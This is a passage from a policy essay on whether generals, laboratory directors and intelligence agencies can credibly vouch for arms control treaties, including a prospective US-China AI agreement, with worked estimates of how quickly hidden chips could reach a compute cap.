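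The experiment was about war, though, and its participants weren't senators. Its results could still matter if generals influence voters and voters influence senators, but both effects look weak. Even if the chiefs' support raised approval of a treaty by 3 points in every state, that would be only about an eighth of the gap in approval of New START between Oklahoma and Hawaii. And Jeong found that state opinion didn't help predict a senator's vote once he accounted for the senator's ideology.

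Polls on New START also give little sign that the officers persuaded Republican voters. About half of Republicans supported the treaty in a CNN poll in April 2010, before the chiefs and the commander of nuclear forces had testified. Republican support was 59 per cent in November and 50 per cent in December, after Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish work on the treaty that year. Jeong found that the fall from November to December could easily be due to chance, and the same is probably true of the earlier rise. Few Americans were following the treaty closely.

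An endorser who publicly changed sides would be a better test of whether endorsements move senators, because the treaty and most of the audience would stay the same. Dole did this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its prospects fell when he opposed it and rose when he supported it. But he had lost the presidential election in between and could cite 28 new conditions, so his position was not the only thing that had changed. Between 1963 and 2010, no serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs publicly endorsed an arms control treaty and then turned against it before the Senate voted.

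## Has the word of generals and laboratory directors lost value?

Party predicts senators' votes on treaties much better than it did in 1963, when three quarters of Republicans backed a Democratic president's test ban. Since New START, Democrats and Republicans have also come to disagree about the military itself, and the Trump administration has removed many senior officers, often without giving a reason. A senator can now more easily suspect that an officer supports a treaty to keep a job. This makes officers less believable only when they agree with the president, and more believable when they disagree. Senators of both parties still ask generals about nuclear weapons.

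### Trust in the military

In June 2026, 61 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). The figure was 82 per cent in 2009 and 72 per cent in 2020. Even so, the military ranked second of the 17 institutions in the poll, behind small business.

The split between the parties is newer. In the same poll, 88 per cent of Republicans had that much confidence in the military, against 61 per cent of independents and 42 per cent of Democrats. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults, so each party's figure is rough, but sampling error can't account for the 46-point gap between Republicans and Democrats. In Gallup's 2024 poll, when Joe Biden was president, the parties barely differed. The national figure was 61 per cent in both polls.

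Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* links Americans' trust in institutions to which party holds power. If that is true of the military, its endorsement will carry the least weight with voters of the party out of power. A president needs senators from that party to reach the two-thirds vote a treaty requires.

However, falling trust does not explain the Senate's record. Confidence was 76 per cent in July 2010, yet 26 Republicans voted against New START that December. It was only 64 per cent in 1998, a year after most Republicans voted for the chemical weapons ban.

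### The officers who left in 2025 and 2026

By November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired or sidelined at least two dozen generals and admirals. The New York Times' *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (2025) described this as unprecedented in recent decades. The removals continued in 2026. Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, and Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) list them with the reasons that officials gave or that news outlets reported. These are the ones that bear most on treaties:

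| Officer | Post | Left | Official reason | Reported background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQ Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | February 2025 | "Not the right man for the moment" | Hegseth objected to Brown's support for diversity policies |
| Lisa Franchetti | Head of the Navy | February 2025 | – | Hegseth had called Franchetti a "DEI hire" |
| Timothy Haugh | National Security Agency and Cyber Command | April 2025 | None | The activist Laura Loomer had pressed Trump to fire Haugh |
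| Jeffrey Kruse | Defense Intelligence Agency | August 2025 | None | The agency's assessment of strikes on Iran had angered Trump |
| David Allvin | Head of the Air Force | Announced August 2025 | Retirement | The Pentagon had planned to ask Allvin to retire |
| Randy George | Head of the Army | April 2026 | Retirement | Hegseth had called on George to step down |
| Brett Sylvia | Chief planner for the Joint Chiefs | October 2026 | – | Lack of confidence, or leaks to the press |

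A dash means that neither list gives an official reason. The account of leaks comes from an official quoted in CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner*. For Kruse, Axios' *The growing list of military ousters under Trump 2.0* (2025) cites a report of a "loss of confidence" and calls the phrase vague.

Four of the eight members of the Joint Chiefs left before their terms ended. None of the reported reasons involved arms control. According to the Washington Examiner's *The military leaders fired within Trump’s first three months*, Hegseth had called for Brown's dismissal on a podcast in November 2024, before taking office, and also wanted to remove any general or admiral involved in diversity programmes. He also wants fewer senior officers, and in September 2026 confirmed a plan to cut a fifth of all generals and admirals by the start of 2027.

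Kruse's dismissal is the most worrying for a treaty. If the reports are right, an intelligence chief lost his job because the agency's analysts reached an unwelcome conclusion. Any agreement that depends on intelligence agencies to catch cheating, including one on AI, would need analysts who are free to reach unwelcome conclusions.

### What agreement is worth when dissent can cost a job

In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a sceptic's endorsement raised a senator's confidence that a treaty was safe from 60 to 91 per cent, above the 75 per cent needed for a yes vote. Suppose the president can now fire the sceptic, and fear of being fired turns some refusals into endorsements.

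| Refusals that become endorsements | Safe treaties backed | Unsafe treaties backed | Senator's confidence after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | 91% |
| A third | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Half | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Once fear turns more than a third of the refusals into endorsements, an endorsement no longer wins this senator's vote. If fear turns all of them into endorsements, the senator learns nothing from one. Even a general who is not afraid, and who honestly thinks a treaty is safe, becomes less persuasive if senators suspect that the general would have endorsed an unsafe one.

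An officer's refusal to endorse a treaty is as persuasive as ever, and it would do even more harm than before if only the most certain officers still dare to refuse. A president who fires dissenters therefore gets more endorsements, but each is less persuasive, and the occasional refusal becomes a bigger risk. An officer who is fired for refusing can still testify, although senators might suspect a grudge.

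Presidents have always been able to remove officers but seem to have hesitated to do it openly. Snyder (2023), in *American Civil–Military Relations and Presidential Power of Removal*, compiled data on every senior defence official from 1947 to 2021. Presidents removed civilians and officers at similar rates overall, but officers appeared to have some protection from the harshest kinds of removal, perhaps because firing a general hurt presidents politically. Presidents were also more likely to remove people they or their party had appointed.

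The removals of February 2025 broke with that pattern, since Biden had nominated Brown, Franchetti and General James Slife, the deputy head of the Air Force, whom Hegseth dismissed at the same time. Trump also seems to have lost little support in the Senate over them. Brown had support among key members of Congress, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump fires chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*. But Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, thanked Brown for his service and expressed confidence in Trump and Hegseth's choice of a successor.

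Snyder also points out that protecting officers from dismissal would weaken elected leaders' control of the military, which depends partly on the threat of removal. A chairman whom no president could fire would be a more credible witness on treaties but a more dangerous official in other ways.

### Presidents have long picked chiefs who agree with them

James Golby, one of the researchers behind the survey experiment on military endorsements, found in his doctoral research that presidents tend to choose generals and admirals whose policy preferences are close to their own. In a 2019 article for Good Authority, he gave the example of Maxwell Taylor, whom Kennedy brought out of retirement. Taylor later helped persuade the other chiefs to support the 1963 test ban. Presidents were therefore already choosing like-minded officers by 1963, and senators could have discounted many of the endorsements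 since then for that reason.

Senators limit the president's choice somewhat. Carl Levin, a Democrat, blocked a second term for Chairman Peter Pace in 2007, and John McCain, a Republican, stopped a nomination in 2015. But a president whose party controls the Senate usually gets the officer he wants. Military Times (2021) cites another of Golby's findings, that presidents of both parties are more likely to appoint officers whose ideologies are similar to their own when their party has a Senate majority.

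Presidents also sometimes misjudge the officers they choose. Reagan chose Admiral William Crowe as chairman because Crowe's briefings impressed him, and the two then clashed over support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Golby doesn't think presidents pick sycophants, either. He found that presidents who get the chairman they want have an easier time carrying out their foreign policy, which he explains by saying that they trust the officers they select.

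Trump personally meets candidates for four-star rank, which Navy Times (2025) called a departure from past practice. A White House spokesperson said the meetings were to ensure that nominees were "war fighters first — not bureaucrats". Whether or not the meetings work as a loyalty test, a sceptical senator can now describe any new four-star general as someone Trump interviewed for the job.

### The cost to the military of taking sides

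Some people worry that the military will lose its reputation for staying out of politics if its leaders publicly support a president's policies. In June 2020, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was photographed with Trump near the White House just after the authorities had forcibly cleared protesters. Several retired officers and members of Congress objected, and Milley apologised, as Sharon Weiner of American University recounts in *Managing the Military* (2022).

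Testifying on a treaty is different, because senators ask for the testimony and the law allows the chiefs to give it. But the White House may then use the testimony as campaign material, as Clinton's did in 1999. Staying silent is also risky. Golby observes that when officers won't give their views on a controversial issue, politicians can claim their support anyway.

Retired officers are a bigger problem because some of them endorse candidates. National Defense University asks new generals and admirals to discuss how such endorsements fit with a nonpartisan military. Crowe endorsed Bill Clinton for president in 1992 and was on Clinton's list of test ban supporters in 1999. A Republican senator could reasonably have given his name less weight than that of another former chairman who had stayed out of elections.

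### Why some senators may trust these officers more

Supporters of the removals think the earlier generals were the political ones. The American Mind's *President Trump Was Right to Fire C.Q. Brown* argues that the Pentagon's leaders had put ideological conformity ahead of discipline and lethality, and that replacing Brown was long overdue. A senator who agrees will have more faith in the officers appointed since, and 88 per cent confidence among Republicans suggests that many of the party's voters do too.

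Trump's replacement of senior generals could help a treaty, depending on which president signs it. If Trump signed one, his officers' support would add little, since Republicans would already trust his judgement of an adversary. But a later Democratic president would need Republican votes and would probably inherit some of the generals Trump chose. Republican senators would give more weight to those generals' endorsement than to that of anyone the new president appointed. Five former secretaries of state made a similar argument for New START in 2010. A Democratic president who fired the inherited generals would lose this advantage.

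Opponents of arms control also still rely on generals. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) quotes the commander of US forces in the Pacific on China's manoeuvres around Taiwan, and a former head of Strategic Command who called China's nuclear build-up "breathtaking". Trachtenberg, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, evidently expects such testimony to persuade readers. Warnings from generals may have kept their value better than reassurances, which would fit Golby's finding that military opposition shifts public opinion more than military backing does.

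### The order to resume nuclear testing

On 29 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Trump Orders Nuclear Weapons Testing for New Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) quotes the announcement and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who called testing "an obvious and logical thing".

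In April Brandon Williams, the nominee to head the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, had told senators that he "would not advise testing" but that the decision was above his pay grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. The morning after the announcement, Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee for Strategic Command, said he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Correll also confirmed that neither Russia nor China was carrying out nuclear explosions, according to *King Questions Strategic Command Nominee on President's Missile Test Claims* (2025), from Senator Angus King's office. That undercut the most obvious reading of "equal basis".

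Correll kept the same position after taking command. Navy Times (2026) reported that in March 2026 he endorsed the government's latest annual finding that the warheads were reliable and needed no nuclear tests. Two days earlier, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, had declined to rule out underground explosions.

This is some evidence that officers will still contradict a president who fires people. But the stand wasn't very brave, because Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already said he did not expect explosive tests (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). Both Correll and Williams avoided telling Trump what to do. By January 2026 Williams was saying it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president on testing (Salem 2026, *NNSA's Williams*).

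The laboratory directors had less need to speak up, since senators could cite their annual reports. On 5 November 2025, Senators Rosen and Heinrich and 14 other senators wrote to Trump that the directors had found for decades, and again that year, that the stockpile did not require explosive testing (Rosen and Heinrich, 2025). Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, made the same argument at a hearing in May 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy*, 2026). The directors did not testify that day, but their conclusions were on record and officials could not withdraw them.

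All 16 senators who signed the letter were Democrats, and four represented Nevada, which has the old test site, or New Mexico, which has two of the three laboratories. The signers would almost certainly have opposed testing anyway. Wicker opened the May hearing by warning about Russian and Chinese nuclear forces and did not mention testing. The experts' judgement gave Democrats a strong argument, but there is little sign that it changed any senator's position. Democrats relied on an admiral even though well under half of Democratic voters have much confidence in the military. Senators seem to care more about whether a witness agrees with them than about the witness's general reputation.

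The experts' answer also left open whether there were political reasons to test. At the same hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada pressed Wright on what he would advise. In the exchange her office published as *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (2026), Wright cited the judgement of the laboratories and Strategic Command and agreed that reliability did not require explosive tests, but added that the president might have "other reasons" to test. The administration has alleged that Russia secretly tested in 2019 and China in 2020, which both deny. A laboratory director can vouch for American warheads but has no special authority on whether the United States should match a rival's tests for political effect.

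Eleven months after Trump's order, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

### The chances of a new arms control treaty

Analysts who disagree about arms control mostly agree that a new treaty would struggle, but few of their reasons concern the standing of generals. Trachtenberg thinks agreements will fail as long as Russia and China see the United States as the main obstacle to their ambitions. He says they want to overturn the existing order, so they have no interest in the stability Americans hope a treaty would bring. A chairman's assurance that the permitted forces were large enough would not address this objection.

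Trachtenberg also quotes supporters of new talks. The chief American negotiator of New START proposed in 2025 that the United States negotiate with Russia and China in parallel, and other analysts urged it to resume talks with Russia without waiting for a settlement in Ukraine. These proposals don't address how a treaty would get 67 votes in the Senate.

In *No Losers*, written after Russia suspended its part in New START's inspections in 2023, Perkovich supports arms control but is pessimistic about the Senate. He considers military endorsement necessary and says it usually has to be obtained in exchange for other weapons. He also argues that polarisation and changes in the Republican Party have made most elected officials unlikely to support any agreement that Russia or China would accept. If he is right, the chiefs could still defeat a treaty by opposing it but could no longer do much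 to get one approved.

Serving senators have talked more about building weapons than limiting them. Wicker told the May 2026 hearing that the contest with China was one "we cannot afford to lose", and asked whether the United States was moving urgently enough.

The Trump administration has meanwhile looked for something smaller than a treaty. In October 2026 it was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). The two governments could probably arrange such visits without a Senate vote, in which case the president would not need a general to persuade senators.

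## Could intelligence agencies vouch that an AI agreement is being kept?

The United States and China spent the autumn of 2026 talking about AI, but they have not agreed on a text that a president could send to the Senate. If they do, senators will want to know whether the United States could catch China breaking the agreement, a question they usually put to the intelligence agencies. The agencies could probably find a very large data centre that China had not declared, but they would struggle to tell what the chips inside a declared one were computing. They have also traditionally left it to others to say whether a treaty is worth having.

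### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, decided in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had not held one since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), an article by a deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first session under Trump took place shortly before Xi visited the United States in September.

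Trump did not seem eager for limits. On the day of the talks he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Afterwards the White House announced that the two countries would hold the dialogue again by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. According to China's account, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two sides could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

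Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC News that both leaders thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what that level was, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the talks Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI.

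Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific the next day, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would also be very hard to monitor, because satellites can't photograph an officer's approval of an order.

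The director of national intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies, already has a leading role in AI policy. In October Trump put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists the other members as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and Trump said their job was to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI.

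This would put Clayton in an awkward position if Trump signed an AI treaty, because Clayton's agencies would estimate how well the United States could monitor a treaty that Clayton might have helped to shape. But senators might be reassured that an official responsible for keeping America ahead had accepted the terms.

### What the agencies told senators about earlier treaties

When a president submits an arms control treaty, the intelligence agencies usually prepare a National Intelligence Estimate, a secret document that gives their joint judgement and records any disagreements. In it, they say how confidently they could detect a violation of each treaty limit. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviews the estimate and reports to other senators. The State Department, with advice from the Pentagon, then judges whether that level of monitoring is good enough.

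SALT II shows why the estimates have to treat each limit separately. The treaty capped the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and restricted changes to existing missiles. To check those changes, analysts also relied on telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Two American listening stations in northern Iran were well placed to pick up telemetry from tests at the main Soviet launch site, but the United States lost both early in 1979, after the Iranian revolution.

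Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, reportedly told senators in private that it could take until 1984 to replace everything the stations had done. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the country could recover enough to verify the treaty in about a year. Both could be right, since Turner meant the whole loss and Brown meant only the part that mattered for SALT II. But a senator who wanted a reason for doubt could quote Turner's date.

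That October the Intelligence Committee found that SALT II would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because it barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately concealing its own weapons. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, still wanted replacements for the Iranian stations first, and he voted against the treaty in the Foreign Relations Committee in November.

The test ban was harder to monitor because it allowed no explosions. Ten days before the 1999 vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not track small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure that Russia was complying. William Cohen, then Secretary of Defense, told senators that the United States could detect testing on a scale that would undermine its deterrent. Cohen's claim covered only testing large enough to matter, while the CIA's assessment also covered smaller tests and was enough for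 the treaty's opponents to make their case.

In 2010 the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee read the same secret estimate on New START and disagreed in public. Kit Bond, a Missouri Republican, told the Senate he had no doubt that the United States could not reliably verify the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, supported the treaty and argued that the agencies would know less about Russian forces without it. Voters could not read the estimate, so they could not judge which senator was summarising it more fairly.

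The Pentagon gave the assurance that undetected cheating would not matter militarily. But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, came closer to endorsing the treaty than intelligence chiefs usually do. He said that, purely from an intelligence perspective, the country was better off with it.

Doubts about monitoring are easier to use in a debate than assurances, because a doubt concerns one definite thing the United States can't see, while an assurance usually also needs someone outside the agency to judge that the unseen thing is unimportant. A statement like Clapper's doesn't need that second judgement. The agencies had to watch Soviet and Russian missiles with or without a treaty, so they could say whether a treaty made the job easier. They also have to watch Chinese AI with or without an agreement.

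### What can anyone observe about AI?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer so far. The team, mostly from the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and studied rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They divide the problem into checking that each country is using its declared chips as it claims and checking that it has no undeclared ones.

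Baker and colleagues propose six methods that could back each other up: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A country can spy without the other side's consent, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of spying as unclear and add that other countries would find its results hard to check.

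How much the agencies could contribute depends on what an agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | What the agencies could look for | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Large buildings, power lines, cooling equipment, chip shipments | Smuggled chips, small scattered sites, computing rented abroad |
| Large training runs | Heavy power use, messages between staff | What the chips are computing |
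| What models can do | Published models, stolen documents, human sources | Secret models, or a weaker model shown to inspectors |
| How people use AI | Military manuals, intercepted orders, defectors | Most individual decisions |

The agencies would be most useful for tracking chips and data centres, because that is the task most like counting missile silos. A site that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide from satellites. American companies have also designed most of the best AI chips, so the US government knows a good deal about who bought them. That advantage may not last, because American sales records will be of little help with Chinese chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy because it was trying to develop its own. AsiaOne also reports that the Commerce Department had just tightened its rules on overseas data centres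 where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A count of data centres inside China would miss those.

A satellite can show that a declared data centre is running but can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need to get inside or attach equipment. They could record the data that passes between chips and compare it with the operator's account of the work. They could also rerun part of the declared training on separate computers that both countries trust and see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues warn that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around such methods. Many of the devices have not yet been built or properly tested.

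Both countries would presumably have to install the equipment, so American data centres would contain devices that China had approved. US intelligence agencies might be the first to object, since they would worry about what else the devices recorded.

**What models can do.** Inspectors would have to establish which model a country was using and then test it. Roytburg describes China as courting other countries with open-source AI, and anyone can download and test a model that its developer has published, but not a secret military model. Even if a test reliably shows that a model satisfies a technical rule, Baker and colleagues caution that the rule may not have reduced the danger that worried the governments.

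Checking compliance with rules on use would depend almost entirely on people. To learn whether Chinese commanders approve every major strike, an agency would need a source inside the command or a copy of its procedures. The software could also change overnight. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple enough to start soon, but they work only if somebody who knows about the violation is willing to talk or lies unconvincingly.

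The closest precedent is discouraging. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them, partly in institutes that looked like ordinary civilian laboratories. Western agencies had suspicions for years but learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. A data centre training a forbidden model may also look ordinary from outside.

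An agreement could make the agencies' job easier by requiring cooperation with inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that negotiators could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. An agency can report with much more confidence that China turned an inspector away than that it trained a particular model.

### An estimate for a cap on training compute

Suppose an agreement caps the amount of computation that anyone may use to train one model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap of this kind among China and the NATO countries, which they would raise in steps as the risks came under control. Analysts would have to begin their estimate by working out how long a hidden site would need to break the cap:

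$$t = \frac{C}{N \, r \, u}$$

$N$ is the number of hidden chips, and the cap, $C$, is $10^{27}$ operations. Each chip can do $r = 10^{15}$ operations a second, achieves a fraction $u = 0.4$ of that speed in practice, and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These numbers are invented but realistic for chips that were common around 2024.

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach the cap |
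|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 28 megawatts | About 4 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | About 9½ months |
| 500,000 | 700 megawatts | About 2 months |

The smallest site would be the easiest to hide but is too slow to be much use, while the largest is fast but very conspicuous. So the analysts would probably concentrate on the mid-sized one, and on the possibility that a cheater would link several small sites.

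Next they would need to estimate the chance of finding the site in time. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A cheater who matched that speed would reach the cap 13½ months after starting to build. If American intelligence had a 10 per cent chance of spotting the site each month, it would have a 76 per cent chance of finding it before the cheater reached the cap.

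But the United States would also need time to respond. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before it withdraws from the agreement, so the United States would have to find the site within the first 9½ months to be free of the cap by the time the cheater reached it. The chance of that is 63 per cent, but it would be 39 per cent if the monthly chance of detection were 5 per cent instead of 10. Most of the classified work behind such an estimate would go into that monthly chance, and senators should ask how the agencies arrived at it.

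The analysts would also have to estimate how often they would be wrong. If they looked at 200 large buildings with unexplained power use and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of them, they would have ten false alarms to sort out, even if there were no real violations. Nuclear test monitoring has produced false alarms too. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a tremor came from a Russian nuclear test near the country's Arctic test site. Seismologists traced it to the seabed well away from the site, and a panel that advised the CIA agreed that it had not been a nuclear explosion.

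Agencies would need to make a separate estimate for declared data centres, because a country could break the cap there too. Without inspections or monitoring devices, an agency would probably have to admit low confidence that it could detect such a violation, and opponents of the treaty would quote that assessment.

Finally, the estimate would go out of date quickly. Finke points out that a cap would not stop AI from improving, because developers would still find better data and methods. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result each year, after one year 50,000 hidden chips could do what had taken 100,000, on half the power, whereas a missile silo stays the same size. The agencies would have to revise their estimate at least once a year, but the Senate votes on a treaty only once.

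### Would senators believe the agencies?

The best argument for relying on intelligence agencies is that they have evidence nobody else has. Academics can study commercial satellite pictures, but only the agencies can combine them with intercepted messages and reports from human sources. A Senate committee is also used to questioning the agencies in secret. And since their job is to suspect other governments, few people would expect them to be naive about China. They should resemble the sceptic in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

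The agencies' reputation for hawkishness doesn't guarantee that both parties will trust them, though. Trump and many other Republicans have been suspicious of them since 2017, when the agencies concluded that Russia had tried to help Trump win the previous year's election. The agencies also stand to gain from a treaty with inspections, which would give them information they could not get otherwise, and probably a larger budget, as the chiefs' fourth safeguard did in 1963.

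Secrecy would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement than it was for New START. Analysts could tell senators how they had found a hidden data centre, but if they told the public, China would learn what to conceal next time. If they kept the method secret, the United States would be asking its allies, and American companies that had accepted costly limits, to take the accusation on trust. Many would remember October 2002, when the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies have also missed real events, such as the preparations for India's nuclear tests in 1998.

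The agencies' leaders are also easy to remove, as Jeffrey Kruse's dismissal from the Defense Intelligence Agency showed, and the president can dismiss the director of national intelligence at any time. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates. The council had recently contradicted Trump's claims about links between a Venezuelan gang and Venezuela's government. Gabbard's office said the aim was to end the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the reason, the dismissal could discourage future heads of the council from contradicting a president.

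Such pressure could distort an intelligence estimate about an AI agreement in either direction. A president who wanted a treaty approved might push analysts to exaggerate what they could detect, and one who later wanted to leave it might push them to find violations. Senators could partly protect themselves by questioning the working analysts as well as their directors and asking for the recorded disagreements between agencies. They could also insist on an unclassified summary approved by both parties' leaders on the Intelligence Committee. That would have made the dispute between Bond and Feinstein easier for outsiders to judge.

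Even agencies free of pressure could give only part of an endorsement. They could most credibly say what Clapper said in 2010, that they would know more with the agreement than without it. That would be true of an AI treaty that opened data centres to inspectors or monitoring devices. They would find it hard to say about the understanding Bessent described, which has so far given them nothing new to look at.

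## Who could vouch that an AI agreement leaves the United States safe?

Even if intelligence agencies could show that China was keeping an AI agreement, senators would still ask whether the United States was safe under it. On nuclear treaties they put that question to the Joint Chiefs, the commander of nuclear forces and the laboratory directors. Nobody is as well placed to answer it for AI. Private companies build the most advanced models and know the most about them, but they also have the most money at stake. The outsiders who could check the companies' claims mostly depend on the companies for access to the models.

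### What gave the nuclear endorsers their weight

Senators had five reasons to listen to the chiefs and the directors:

- They ran what the treaty would limit. Strategic Command would have had to fight with the missiles New START allowed, and the laboratories designed and maintained the warheads.
- They saw secret data, such as war plans and the results of past nuclear tests.
- They had a duty to assess it. The laboratory directors must report on the warheads every year, whether or not a treaty is pending.
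- Senators expected them to dislike limits, so their support was informative.
- They could name a price. The chiefs' four safeguards in 1963 and the directors' six in 1995 gave presidents a way to meet their objections.

An endorsement was weaker when one of these was missing. The admirals who backed the Law of the Sea Convention in 2012 knew far more about navigation than the Senate did, but nobody had expected them to oppose it.

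An AI endorser would also face the broader question of whether the United States could safely give up its lead in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a strict agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training a model with more than $10^{24}$ operations, which some existing models already exceed. It would also ban keeping more than about $500,000 worth of AI chips, at 2025 prices, outside monitored sites. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but accepts that the agreement would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information to inspectors.

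Someone vouching for an agreement to limit AI would have to say whether American forces could do without better models, whether the country could defend its computer networks if somebody broke the limit, and whether the limit would make AI less dangerous. A general could judge the military questions, but only AI scientists could say much about the danger from AI, and they disagree.

The table rates the main candidates on the five advantages.

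| Candidate | Runs the capability | Sees secret data | Duty to assess | Expected to resist limits | Can name a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and Cyber Command | As users | Yes | For hacking ability | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons laboratories | Partly | Government data, some company data | For nuclear risks | Somewhat | Yes |
| CAISI and NIST | No | Some company data | By policy, not law | No | Weakly |
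| National Academies | No | If a sponsor arranges it | When the government asks | No | Can only recommend |
| METR | No | If a company agrees | None | No | No |
| AI companies | Yes | Their own | Own policies, some state law | Depends on the company | Yes |

### The chiefs and Cyber Command

Cyber Command carries out the military's operations in computer networks and has about 6,000 people in its operational teams. Its commander has traditionally also run the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that makes the NSA's director the government's main judge of how well AI models can hack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a secret set of tests and has the director decide which models are capable enough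 to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may, but don't have to, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

This officer would be the nearest equivalent to the commander of nuclear forces, with Senate confirmation, secret test results and practical experience of what the technology can do to an enemy. The officer's support would also be surprising, because accepting limits on future models would mean giving up something the armed forces want. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

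If the chiefs followed the pattern of 1963, they might ask for several things in return for their support: more money for network defence, a strong research programme within the limits, and data centres kept ready to resume large training runs if China withdrew. This is a guess, because they have not yet had an AI treaty to set conditions on.

The order covers hacking, so the director has no matching duty to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Outsiders would also find the tests hard to assess. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that the administration had settled the details, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News'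 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Senators could learn the NSA's judgement of a model only in private.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres working mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they do not depend on AI developers for money. Their checks would give senators a second opinion from people with security clearances, but would not protect the director's job, which Timothy Haugh lost in 2025 without an official explanation.

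### The weapons laboratories

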